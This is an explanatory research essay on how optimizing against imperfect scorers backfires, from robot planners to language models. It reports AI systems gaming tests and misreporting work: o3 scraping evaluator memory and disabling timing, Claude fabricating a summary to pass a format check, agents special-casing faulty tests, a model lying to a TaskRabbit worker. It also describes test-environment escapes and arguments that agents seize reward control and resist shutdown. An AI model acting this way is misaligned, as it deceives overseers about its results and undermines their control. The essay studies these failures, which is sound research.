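Searching harder for high-scoring plans can worsen a planner's results, even when its policy and scorer stay the same. On some tasks it helps. The outcome depends largely on how well the scorer ranks the plans the planner actually compares, which the usual accuracy checks don't measure.

### A planner with adjustable search strength

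Bakshi and Bose studied this with simulated robots. For each task they trained a policy to imitate recorded behaviour, which they call the cloned policy. They also trained a scorer on pairs of short clips, where a label marks the better clip of each pair. If r̂(A) is the total score of clip A, training fits the scorer so that

$$P(A\text{ better than }B)=\frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)}+e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

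matches the labels as well as possible. After this, both the policy and the scorer stayed fixed. The planner uses a standard method called model predictive path integral control, which repeats these steps throughout an episode:

1. Take the next 20 actions that the cloned policy would carry out.
2. Make 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise.
3. Run each variant in a simulator and add up its scores. Call the total for plan i Ĵᵢ.
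4. Give each plan a weight:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\hat J_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\hat J_j/\lambda}}$$

5. Average the plans using these weights, carry out the first action of the average, and start again.

The temperature λ sets the strength of the search. If one plan scores one point more than another, it gets 1.4 times the other's weight in the paper's "gentle search" (λ = 3). In hard search (λ = 0.01), it gets about 10⁴³ times the weight, so the top plan usually determines the action alone.

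In the main experiments, the planner used the task's true simulator, so it predicted the results of its actions correctly. Bakshi and Bose also ran it with the task's true reward as a perfect scorer, to separate the learned scorer's errors from the planner's other weaknesses. Only λ changes between gentle and hard search, so any difference comes from runtime optimization. But the designers gave this planner its scorer as an objective, so the experiment doesn't test whether a trained policy treats its own evaluations as a score to maximize.

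### Harder search, lower return

The table shows the average true return, which is the reward for a whole episode under the task's real reward function. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated walking robots. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
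| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With a learned scorer, hard search did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy in every row. With the perfect scorer, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper. The Hopper robot usually fell over before the end of the episode, which a 20-step plan is too short to predict, so the learned scorer accounts for only part of the loss on Hopper.

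Noise in the plans also lowers the return. On the drawer task, averaging all 256 plans with equal weights gave a return of 852, compared with 898 for the cloned policy. Hard search with the synthetic labels gave only 504, so most of its shortfall from the cloned policy came from how the planner used the scores.

The human labels gave the most extreme result. One of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which was truly better. With gentle search on the resulting scorer, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs. With hard search, it opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, although the cloned policy had opened it in all 10 of its runs. Using 500 labels from both researchers didn't help.

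On a fifth task, opening a window, hard search raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, however many labels the scorer had learned from. Noise damaged the plans less on this task, and choosing plans by score more than made up for the damage. On other tasks, more labels sometimes made search safe. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, but still cut it from 977 to 319 on the plate task.

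These are small simulated tasks with small networks, and most settings had only 10 runs, so the exact sizes of the losses may mean little for other systems. But the direction of the effect was fairly robust. Hard search also lowered the return on HalfCheetah and the drawer task when the planner used a learned simulator, and it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs when the scorer judged camera images.

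### Why the accuracy check gave no warning

Developers usually check a scorer by counting how often it picks the better option in labelled pairs set aside for testing. The scorer trained on 500 drawer labels was right 88% of the time on this test. But across the 256 plans that the planner compared, the correlation between the scorer's ratings and the true returns averaged only 0.07. The labelled clips ranged from almost clean to very noisy attempts, while the planner's options are variants of a single plan, so the scorer probably has to judge much finer differences during planning.

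The check can also understate how well the scorer tracks the true reward on the planner's options. On Hopper, the correlation between the two was 0.08 at individual steps of the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's options.

The scorer trained on human drawer labels had the highest accuracy, 97%, but was the worst to plan with. The researcher could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. To see whether this mattered, Bakshi and Bose trained new scorers on labels from the true returns. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, both when they used all 300 pairs and when they left out 55 at random. When they left out the 55 close pairs, it never opened the drawer. Those comparisons apparently mattered most for planning. Leaving close pairs out of a test also makes a scorer look better than it is.

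A similar problem occurs outside robotics. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment. A common method, which uses one predictive model to choose assignments and estimate their benefit, reported gains of about 60%. They also show that these false gains can persist when the model is accurate on held-out data and when a second model, trained on separate data, evaluates the assignments. Both models can make the same errors in situations that the past data rarely covered, and optimization moves decisions towards those situations.

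Bakshi and Bose used the disagreement among five scorers to estimate the scorers' error. Their estimate was too low by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes. For similar reasons, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated checks for robot policies, argues that a checker's accuracy on examples produced without a search overstates its value.

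### How large can the error get?

Bakshi and Bose derived an exact limit on how far a search can go wrong in one situation. Let Δ be the true gain from the search, which is the weighted average of the plans' true returns minus their plain average. Let Δ̂ be the same gain according to the scorer. The limit is

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\sigma_e\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Np_i-1)^2}$$

Here the error spread σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the N plans. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't count, because it doesn't affect the weights. The distance s measures how far the weights are from equal. The gap between the two gains is the average, over all plans, of a plan's extra weight times its error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average can't exceed s times σₑ.

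With equal weights, s is zero and the search can't lose anything. If all the weight goes to one of 256 plans, s is √255, or about 16, so the scorer may overstate the gain by up to 16 error spreads. The overstatement reaches that limit when the scorer rates the other 255 plans correctly and overrates the chosen one. A single large error adds little to the spread across all 256 plans, but the planner picks the plan with that error.

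The predicted gain grows much more slowly than the worst-case error. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of N scores lies about √(2 ln N) score spreads above the average. For 256 plans, the formula gives 3.3, a little above the exact average of about 2.8. A true gain is therefore certain only if the error spread is less than roughly a fifth of the score spread. With 10,000 plans, the predicted gain rises to about 4.3 score spreads, but the worst-case error rises to 100 error spreads.

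The planner is much safer spreading its weight evenly over the 64 highest-scoring of the 256 plans. In that case s is only 1.7, while the predicted gain is still about 1.3 score spreads, so a gain is guaranteed if the error spread is no more than about 0.73 score spreads. Once the error spread reaches the score spread, no way of weighting the plans guarantees a gain.

These are worst cases, and a scorer's errors usually aren't concentrated on the chosen plan. Hard search improved the average plan choice in most settings. But its losses in the worst situation of each setting ranged from 1.6 to 8 standard deviations of the true return across settings. An episode has 150 or 200 steps, so the planner has many chances to reach such a situation.

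The typical effect of more search follows a simple curve. Bakshi and Bose measured how far the weights had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. On each task, the change in true return was close to

$$\Delta J\approx a\,d-b\,d^2$$

On the walking robots, the return rose until d was about 1.2 for HalfCheetah and 1.0 for Hopper, and then fell. Putting all the weight on one of 256 plans gives a d of about 2.4, well past both peaks. The return fell from the start on the plate task and on the drawer task with 500 labels, but rose throughout on the window task.

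Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same kind of curve for language models. They let a learned reward model pick the best of n answers and used a larger reward model as the true standard. They fitted the curve with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

### The optimizer's curse

Anyone who chooses by noisy estimates should expect some disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the estimate of the chosen option tends to be too high even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option gets 0.85 less than expected on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

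Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let Vᵢ be the estimate of option i and μᵢ its true value. Let i* be the option with the highest estimate and k the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_k-\mu_k$$

because i* has at least as high an estimate as k and at most as high a true value. The right side is zero on average, since the estimate for k is unbiased. The average disappointment on the left therefore can't be negative.

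Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be worthwhile. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), if the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, although the average disappointment is 0.54. The optimizer's curse explains why a planner gets less than its scores predict, but it doesn't by itself explain why hard search does worse than no search.

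Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise can't explain such a loss either, because choosing by the proxy still raises the expected true reward. Since the true reward eventually fell in their experiments, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that another Goodhart effect is involved.

The standard remedy for the curse is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. This lowers high estimates, especially uncertain ones, so a planner could then prefer a plan with a slightly lower but more reliable score. The correction requires knowing how large the errors are on the plans being compared, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

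### Overrated states and broken promises

To find out how intensive search fails, Bakshi and Bose had the scorer rate the episodes that the robot carried out. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this rating rose sharply as the true return fell. The arm moved to a corner of the workspace that never appears in the training data and stayed there, because the scorer rated that corner highly. Bakshi and Bose classify this as extremal Goodhart. The behaviour is a clear exploit, and training-time selection didn't produce it, since the cloned policy never went to that corner and no reward had reinforced going there.

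On the plate task, and on the drawer task with human labels, the scorer's rating of the episode fell along with the true return. Each plan scored well when the planner chose it, but the robot carried out only one action before planning again, and the episode never reached the predicted score. With the human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the drawer handle. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. The planner did badly even by its own scorer's rating, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an exploit.

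The paper acknowledges that the two patterns are an interpretation, but a test of a possible remedy offers some support for it. Training five scorers and subtracting a penalty wherever their ratings disagreed raised the return of hard search on the drawer with synthetic labels from 504 to 801, presumably because the scorers disagreed about the unfamiliar corner. With human labels, the return only reached 261, and the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs.

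### Labelling what the planner does

The most effective repair was to label clips from the planner's own episodes. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 synthetic labels, let the planner use it, and then added another 250 labels on clips from the resulting episodes. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 using a scorer trained on 500 ordinary labels. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the return to 975, which is better than the cloned policy's return and about the same as the return with 2,000 ordinary labels. They tried this only on the drawer.

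*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing among computer programs. When a learned scorer picked the best of N programs, the true quality of its choice peaked near N = 512 and then fell, reaching 0.104 at N = 2,048. When the choice was based on running the programs instead, quality kept rising and reached 0.831. The paper also tested repeatedly running the 32 programs with the highest learned scores and retraining the scorer on the results. After ten rounds, the quality of the scorer's top choice had risen from 0.154 to 0.306, while without retraining it had fallen to 0.125.

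A less resource-intensive option is to measure the scorer's errors and limit the search accordingly. Bakshi and Bose compared the true returns within 100 pairs of the planner's own plans and used the results to set the search strength. The arm then succeeded in all 50 runs in each of the three drawer and plate settings. It kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return, so the rule prevented the large losses, but searching was still no better than not searching.

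A deployed robot would need a person to rank those pairs. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer data ranked them, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. The researcher had called about 70% of the pairs ties, which left easier pairs on which the scorer looked more reliable than it was. After a correction for the ties, the drawer opened in all 10 runs.

### Choosing among a policy's own suggestions

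A planner can also do damage by picking from several actions that a policy suggests. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested this on a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. The policy suggested N short sequences of actions, and a simulator with deliberately introduced errors picked which one to carry out.

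Over 60 test cases, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of episodes in which the robot finished its task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%. More search helped a little on average despite the errors, but it did harm on some tasks. For example, the robot's success rate at handing over a can of soda fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. However, each of those two rates comes from ten episodes, and Khattar and colleagues picked the examples after seeing the results.

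Their analysis of single decisions is more informative. They replayed saved decisions with a rule that rejected any action the flawed simulator predicted to be unsafe. The chosen action was still unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. No filter based on the same simulator could have caught these unsafe actions.

### Flaws in the planner's predictions

A planner can exploit errors in its world model, the part that predicts what its actions will do, as well as errors in its score. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), for instance, a planner found actions that its learned model predicted would make a simulated humanoid float in midair.

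Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how this develops during a search. In one of their tasks, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the world model predicts will end closest to the goal, and samples new ones near those. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round:

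| Rounds of search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Between rounds 11 and 30, the predicted distance to the goal shrank while the real distance grew. The failure was traced to an error in the training data, where the recorded positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the images. The model had therefore learned to underestimate how far each action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's results on the standard prediction test looked normal. After further training on corrected positions, the planner solved 82% of the problems at 30 rounds.

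Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planning method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that an imperfect model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if the set of policies is large enough. Whether a planner encounters such a pair depends on its search. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a planner can plan while keeping the resulting error small.

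Feedback from the real environment also helps. In the usual procedure for the door task, the planner stops each search after 10 rounds, carries out the plan, and plans again from wherever the agent ends up. Planning twice this way, the original planner solved 88% of the problems, even with the flawed world model.

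## Have language models found exploits at runtime that training did not teach?

Language models have sometimes found exploits at runtime that training did not teach, mostly when a loop scores a model's attempts and lets it try again. With their parameters fixed, models in such loops have found exploits that they rarely or never used in single attempts. It is much harder to show that a model planned a new exploit without such a loop, because training may have taught it something similar and developers rarely publish their training data.

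### Three possible origins

Suppose the coding agent alters the record on the company's results server (Exploit B). Its training may have rewarded other kinds of tampering, and the habit may have carried over. The behaviour may also come from pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about people who falsify records. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic gave this kind of explanation when its Claude model threatened blackmail in tests, tracing the threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Or the agent may have made a new plan after working out, from what it saw on the server, that changing the record would produce a pass.

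An exploit can originate partly in training and partly at runtime, because it requires both a willingness to cheat and a method that works in the situation. An agent could acquire the willingness in training and work out the method at runtime.

Three tests help to tell the origins apart:

1. Was the situation absent from training? If so, no reward can have reinforced the exploit there, although rewards for similar exploits may have made it more likely.
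2. Does the exploit become more common when the same model reasons longer or makes more attempts? A habit should usually appear without much reasoning. But more attempts also give a rare habit more chances to appear, so researchers need to compare repeated attempts with an equal number of separate ones.
3. Does the exploit depend on details that the model first learned during the task, such as where the server keeps its records? If researchers change such a detail and the exploit changes to match, the model must have worked out part of the method on the spot.

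None of these tests is conclusive. For example, a general habit of finding and editing the file that holds the score would adapt to new details and so pass the third test.

### Repeated attempts with feedback

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) ran a clean version of the second test, using Denison and colleagues' checklist task, in which only falsifying the checklist earns a high reward. After each failed attempt, they showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts still in its context.

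GPT-4o mini never found the exploit in 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it found the exploit in 2% of 512 series of attempts. Extra attempts alone can't explain this. Given no successes in 10,000 attempts, the success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03% per attempt, and at that rate ten separate attempts would include a success only 0.3% of the time. For the other models, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%, and more capable models generally needed fewer rounds.

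This counts as runtime discovery. Whatever GPT-4o mini's training contained, it had not made the exploit likely enough to appear even once in 10,000 attempts. However, the researchers pushed the models towards the exploit by asking them to raise their reward on a task they could not pass honestly. Reflection alone also never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to edit the reward code, the last exploit in Denison and colleagues' series.

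Discoveries like this can later enter training. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its own successful attempts at the easier tasks. When the model had used reflection to produce those attempts, the fine-tuned version edited its reward code in two of three runs, though very rarely. It never did so after training on single attempts, but two of the three single-attempt runs ended early, so the comparison is weak.

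Feedback can also inflate a score without any identifiable trick. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays five times, guided by comments and scores from the same model prompted as a judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters using the same rubric, and the human scores fell in the last round. The researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens within a conversation while the model's parameters stay fixed.

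Another copy of the judge scored each essay without the conversation, and its scores were close to the human ones. So the inflation seems to come from the history that the author and the judge shared, not from the essays alone. When the two received different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a milder effect.

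The proxy failed at runtime here, but nothing suggests that the author model planned to exploit the judge. It revised the essays according to the feedback, as instructed. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent paper, by a different Pan and colleagues, in which repeatedly rewriting tweets to make them more engaging also made them more toxic.

### Search loops around a model

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes fast programs for graphics processors. It combined existing language models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, with an evolutionary search, which keeps the best programs so far and generates variations on them. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. But the newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user found that some programs used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Sakana then acknowledged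 the exploit in a statement included in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a hack that may work similarly. The program does nothing, and the evaluation code reads its output from reused memory, which can still hold the correct answer.

A search can find such an exploit without any model intending it. If one of many program variations happens to skip the calculation and still passes the tests, it looks extremely fast, so the search keeps it. This is selection in the territory, much like training, but the loop selects programs instead of parameters. The system as a whole therefore discovered the exploit at runtime. It is unknown whether the models that wrote the programs understood the flaw or had learned similar tricks in training.

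Similar failures are common in such loops. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues studied thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly improved a program, using three frontier models and five agent designs. They checked the results on tasks held back from the agents. According to the version of the study in *SpecBench* (2026), 73.8% of optimizations of graphics code and 46.8% of those on algorithm problems improved the proxy without improving results on the real tasks. Some of these cases may be ordinary overfitting to the visible tasks.

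*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, many of them from the researchers involved. Two come from search loops around language models. In one, a model wrote programming puzzles and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of skills. When the archive started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't need. The labeller copied these lists, so the archive filled with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

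In the other, an evolutionary search looked for prompts that would make a model respond unsafely. It also found strange prompts that made the evaluator classify safe responses as unsafe. Both loops used their evaluator's judgment to decide what to keep, so they could exploit its mistakes without further training, as Bakshi and Bose's planner did.

Several of the collection's other stories do not count as runtime discovery, because the agents learned the exploits during reinforcement learning. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for instance, agents learned to exploit a flaw in the physics to ride on boxes. In the video game NetHack, an agent was supposed to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. It learned to stay on the first level and eat a hallucinogenic mold, which made other monsters randomly look like the Oracle. This satisfied the reward function, and the agent "succeeded"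 40% of the time.

### Does more reasoning lead to more exploits?

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) varied how much the same models reasoned. They used eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something unintended, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota. They compared 2,480 tokens of reasoning with 16,000 for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used the developers' low and high reasoning levels for the other models.

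All six models used exploits more often at the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. The two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning.

Reasoning can lead a model to an exploit or make it reconsider one. The Claude results are consistent with a learned habit that a little reasoning interrupts. The OpenAI models showed the largest increases, which fits runtime planning better, but extra reasoning could also help a model carry out a learned habit that takes several steps.

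One transcript shows how a model can work out an exploit during a task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script tested only the format, and invented a summary in that format. A useful follow-up could replace the script with one that compares each summary with its article. If the model then reported the empty file, its exploit probably depended on what it had read in the original script.

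Training had a clearer effect than the amount of reasoning. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning used exploits 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version. The rate rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Since these models had trained on coding problems, habits from training may explain much of the difference. But reinforcement learning also makes models better at complicated tasks, and the versions with more of it more often mentioned how a task would be scored. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the frontier models' training, so they could not separate the effect of reinforced exploits from that of a general reasoning style.

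*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) measured activations inside models that researchers had fine-tuned on data containing some hacking. With the same parameters and prompts, written reasoning increased the activations associated with hacking in Llama and Falcon models. In Qwen models, the effect was weaker or reversed. These activations may not always lead to an exploit.

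### Learning to cheat from a teammate

An agent can also pick up an exploit from another agent's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all released models with fixed parameters. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade special-casing or changing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

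Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. The table shows how much the agents' behaviour depended on what they read:

| What the agents saw | Cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | 6% with an empty record and no such sentence |
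| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| A new problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| A new problem and notes by an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% with notes by an agent that had seen an empty record |

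No parameters changed, so these differences come from the text in the agents' context. The last two rows also show that the lesson was stored mainly in the conversation. It carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, but mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat may act as permission or may show agents a method that works. The sentence about acceptance supports the first explanation, since it raised cheating without showing any method. However, when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated, which suggests that seeing a method also matters.

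At runtime, the agents acquired a tendency to cheat, but they didn't discover a new kind of exploit. Some had already cheated when working alone, and special-casing tests is a well-known hack in training environments. The shared record mostly seems to have brought out something the model could already do. Other models reacted differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, perhaps because it was trained differently. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often a first cheat would appear in real teams.

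### When training data are private

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports exploits by OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the memory of the running evaluation for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned that answer. The program also disabled a function that the evaluation needed to measure the running time.

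This method fits the particular scoring system, so o3 probably worked out at least part of it during the task. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one group of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another group in which it could see the whole scoring function. But the tasks with the visible scoring function may also have been harder, and METR ran the two groups with different software around the model.

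The willingness to cheat probably came from training, as METR concludes. Its tests give the model no reward, but they presumably resemble the environments where the model earned rewards in training. In one programming task, o3 often tried to read stored answers that did not exist. It can't have inferred this plan from anything it found there, so habit is the better explanation. In another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. METR also asked o3 10 times whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

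Most likely, training taught o3 to look for ways around a test, and o3 worked out some of the details at runtime. This doesn't settle whether o3 aims for reward itself. Only OpenAI could check whether o3 had already used the same trick in training.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Reasoning models such as o1-preview often tampered with the game without any hint, whereas GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told it that normal play would not work. This could mean that reasoning at runtime led to the exploit. But reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also note that the study covers only one toy setting.

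During a safety test, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. This is weaker evidence of a new runtime exploit than it first seems. Dharna and colleagues explain that the researchers had suggested hiring a worker, provided the account and operated the browser. The model came up with the lie in reply to the worker's question, but pretraining text contains plenty of similar excuses, so it may not have needed a new strategy.

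Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude, acting on real systems, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a website, and worked around restrictions on data access. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. These particular systems may never have appeared in training, but Claude could have developed a general habit of getting around obstacles there, and outsiders have no way to check.

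Developers are in a better position to tell whether training taught a behavior, because they have access to the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic attributed the habit to training environments that did mention a reviewer, and restarted training from a point before the model had learned it. Someone without access to the training might have mistaken the notes for a new strategy.

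Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with loopholes. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its tasks. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of the company's public models. As in the earlier emergent misalignment experiments, the willingness to misbehave came from training, even if the model had to work out the steps in each simulation.

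Access to the training data doesn't always show whether training taught a behavior, though. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic looked in training for the source of the biased reasoning behind one of the incidents, but found no single root cause. Such reasoning occurred in some reinforcement learning transcripts, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Pretraining, side effects of other training and the circumstances of the task remain possible explanations.

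## Which kind of optimization does the case for catastrophe need?

The case for a sudden takeover by an AI system depends on runtime planning. Training can't have rewarded a takeover, because none has happened, but it can produce a system that plans one. People could also lose control gradually to systems that pursue measurable targets. That wouldn't require any system to plan ahead, because repeated selection after deployment could have the same effect as planning.

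### The argument premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. In *Goodhart's Curse*, designers try to convey their true values V to a powerful AI, which ends up with a utility function U that only approximates them. Even without ill will, an AI looking for very high values of U tends to find places where U is higher than V, because errors are common among extreme values.

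In the article's example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate picks a −$20 action about 90% of the time and loses about $17 on average. Picking at random would lose $5 on average. If the estimates for all ten actions were equally reliable, picking the highest would beat picking at random.

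The argument for catastrophe has four premises, and each means something different for training and for a planner:

1. **The proxy is imperfect.** This is almost certainly true of the training reward and of any scorer that designers give to a planner. A learned objective may also differ from the designers' purpose, and nobody can check it by reading it.
2. **Something optimizes the proxy strongly.** Training optimizes the training reward. A planner optimizes its scorer or its learned objective.
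3. **Strong optimization reaches states where proxy and purpose diverge.** Training can reach only states that occur in training. A planner can reach any state that its actions lead to, if its predictions are good enough to guide it there.
4. **Some of those states are catastrophic.** A training sandbox contains few such states, if any. A planner with access to real systems may be able to bring them about.

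An argument goes wrong if it switches between training-time selection and runtime optimization. For example, it may start from the fact that developers trained a system hard on a reward, and conclude that the system will search the world for extreme values of that reward. Yudkowsky's U is a utility function that the AI itself uses, so his argument applies most directly to a planner with a scorer. *Goodhart's Curse* extends the argument to gradient ascent over policies, which also follows upward errors. However, training can follow only errors that affect its measurements. The article also acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out the exact conditions for the curse.

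Even a small error in the proxy can be enough. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate state to reach a goal with reward M, then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for every step in the intermediate state, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever. An agent that finds the best policy for the proxy would do this, but one that had merely learned to head for the goal would still reach it.

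Telling the AI to treat U as an uncertain estimate doesn't remove the problem, because the designers still have to define what U estimates. In another example from *Goodhart's Curse*, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it learns from people's objections. Later it scans a brain, concludes that heroin best fits the definition, and stops treating shouts of "stop!" as information.

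### An agent that learns what its reward means

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that being sent the reward is what matters. No observation can refute this, so the agent has an incentive to take control of its reward.

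Suppose the coding agent keeps receiving rewards after deployment and learns from them. Its past rewards could have come from working software or from a recorded pass. It can test which by altering a record while the software is still broken. If the reward arrives anyway, the agent has a reason to keep altering records. If it also plans for the long term, it has a reason to stop anyone from correcting the records or shutting down the server.

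In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
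3. It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. It can cheaply test this hypothesis against the intended one.
5. If it has a wide enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The optimizer here is a planner that keeps learning at runtime, and the proxy is the reward signal as the planner understands it. Cohen names several kinds of agent that the argument doesn't cover. One that has only played chess may never consider that its reward comes from a computer's memory. One that cares only about the near future may not find the test worth running, and one that stops learning can't run it at all. But Cohen expects most developers to want agents that plan far ahead and keep learning. Fixing a model's parameters may not prevent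 this learning, since McKee-Reid and colleagues' models found exploits by reading about their rewards within a conversation.

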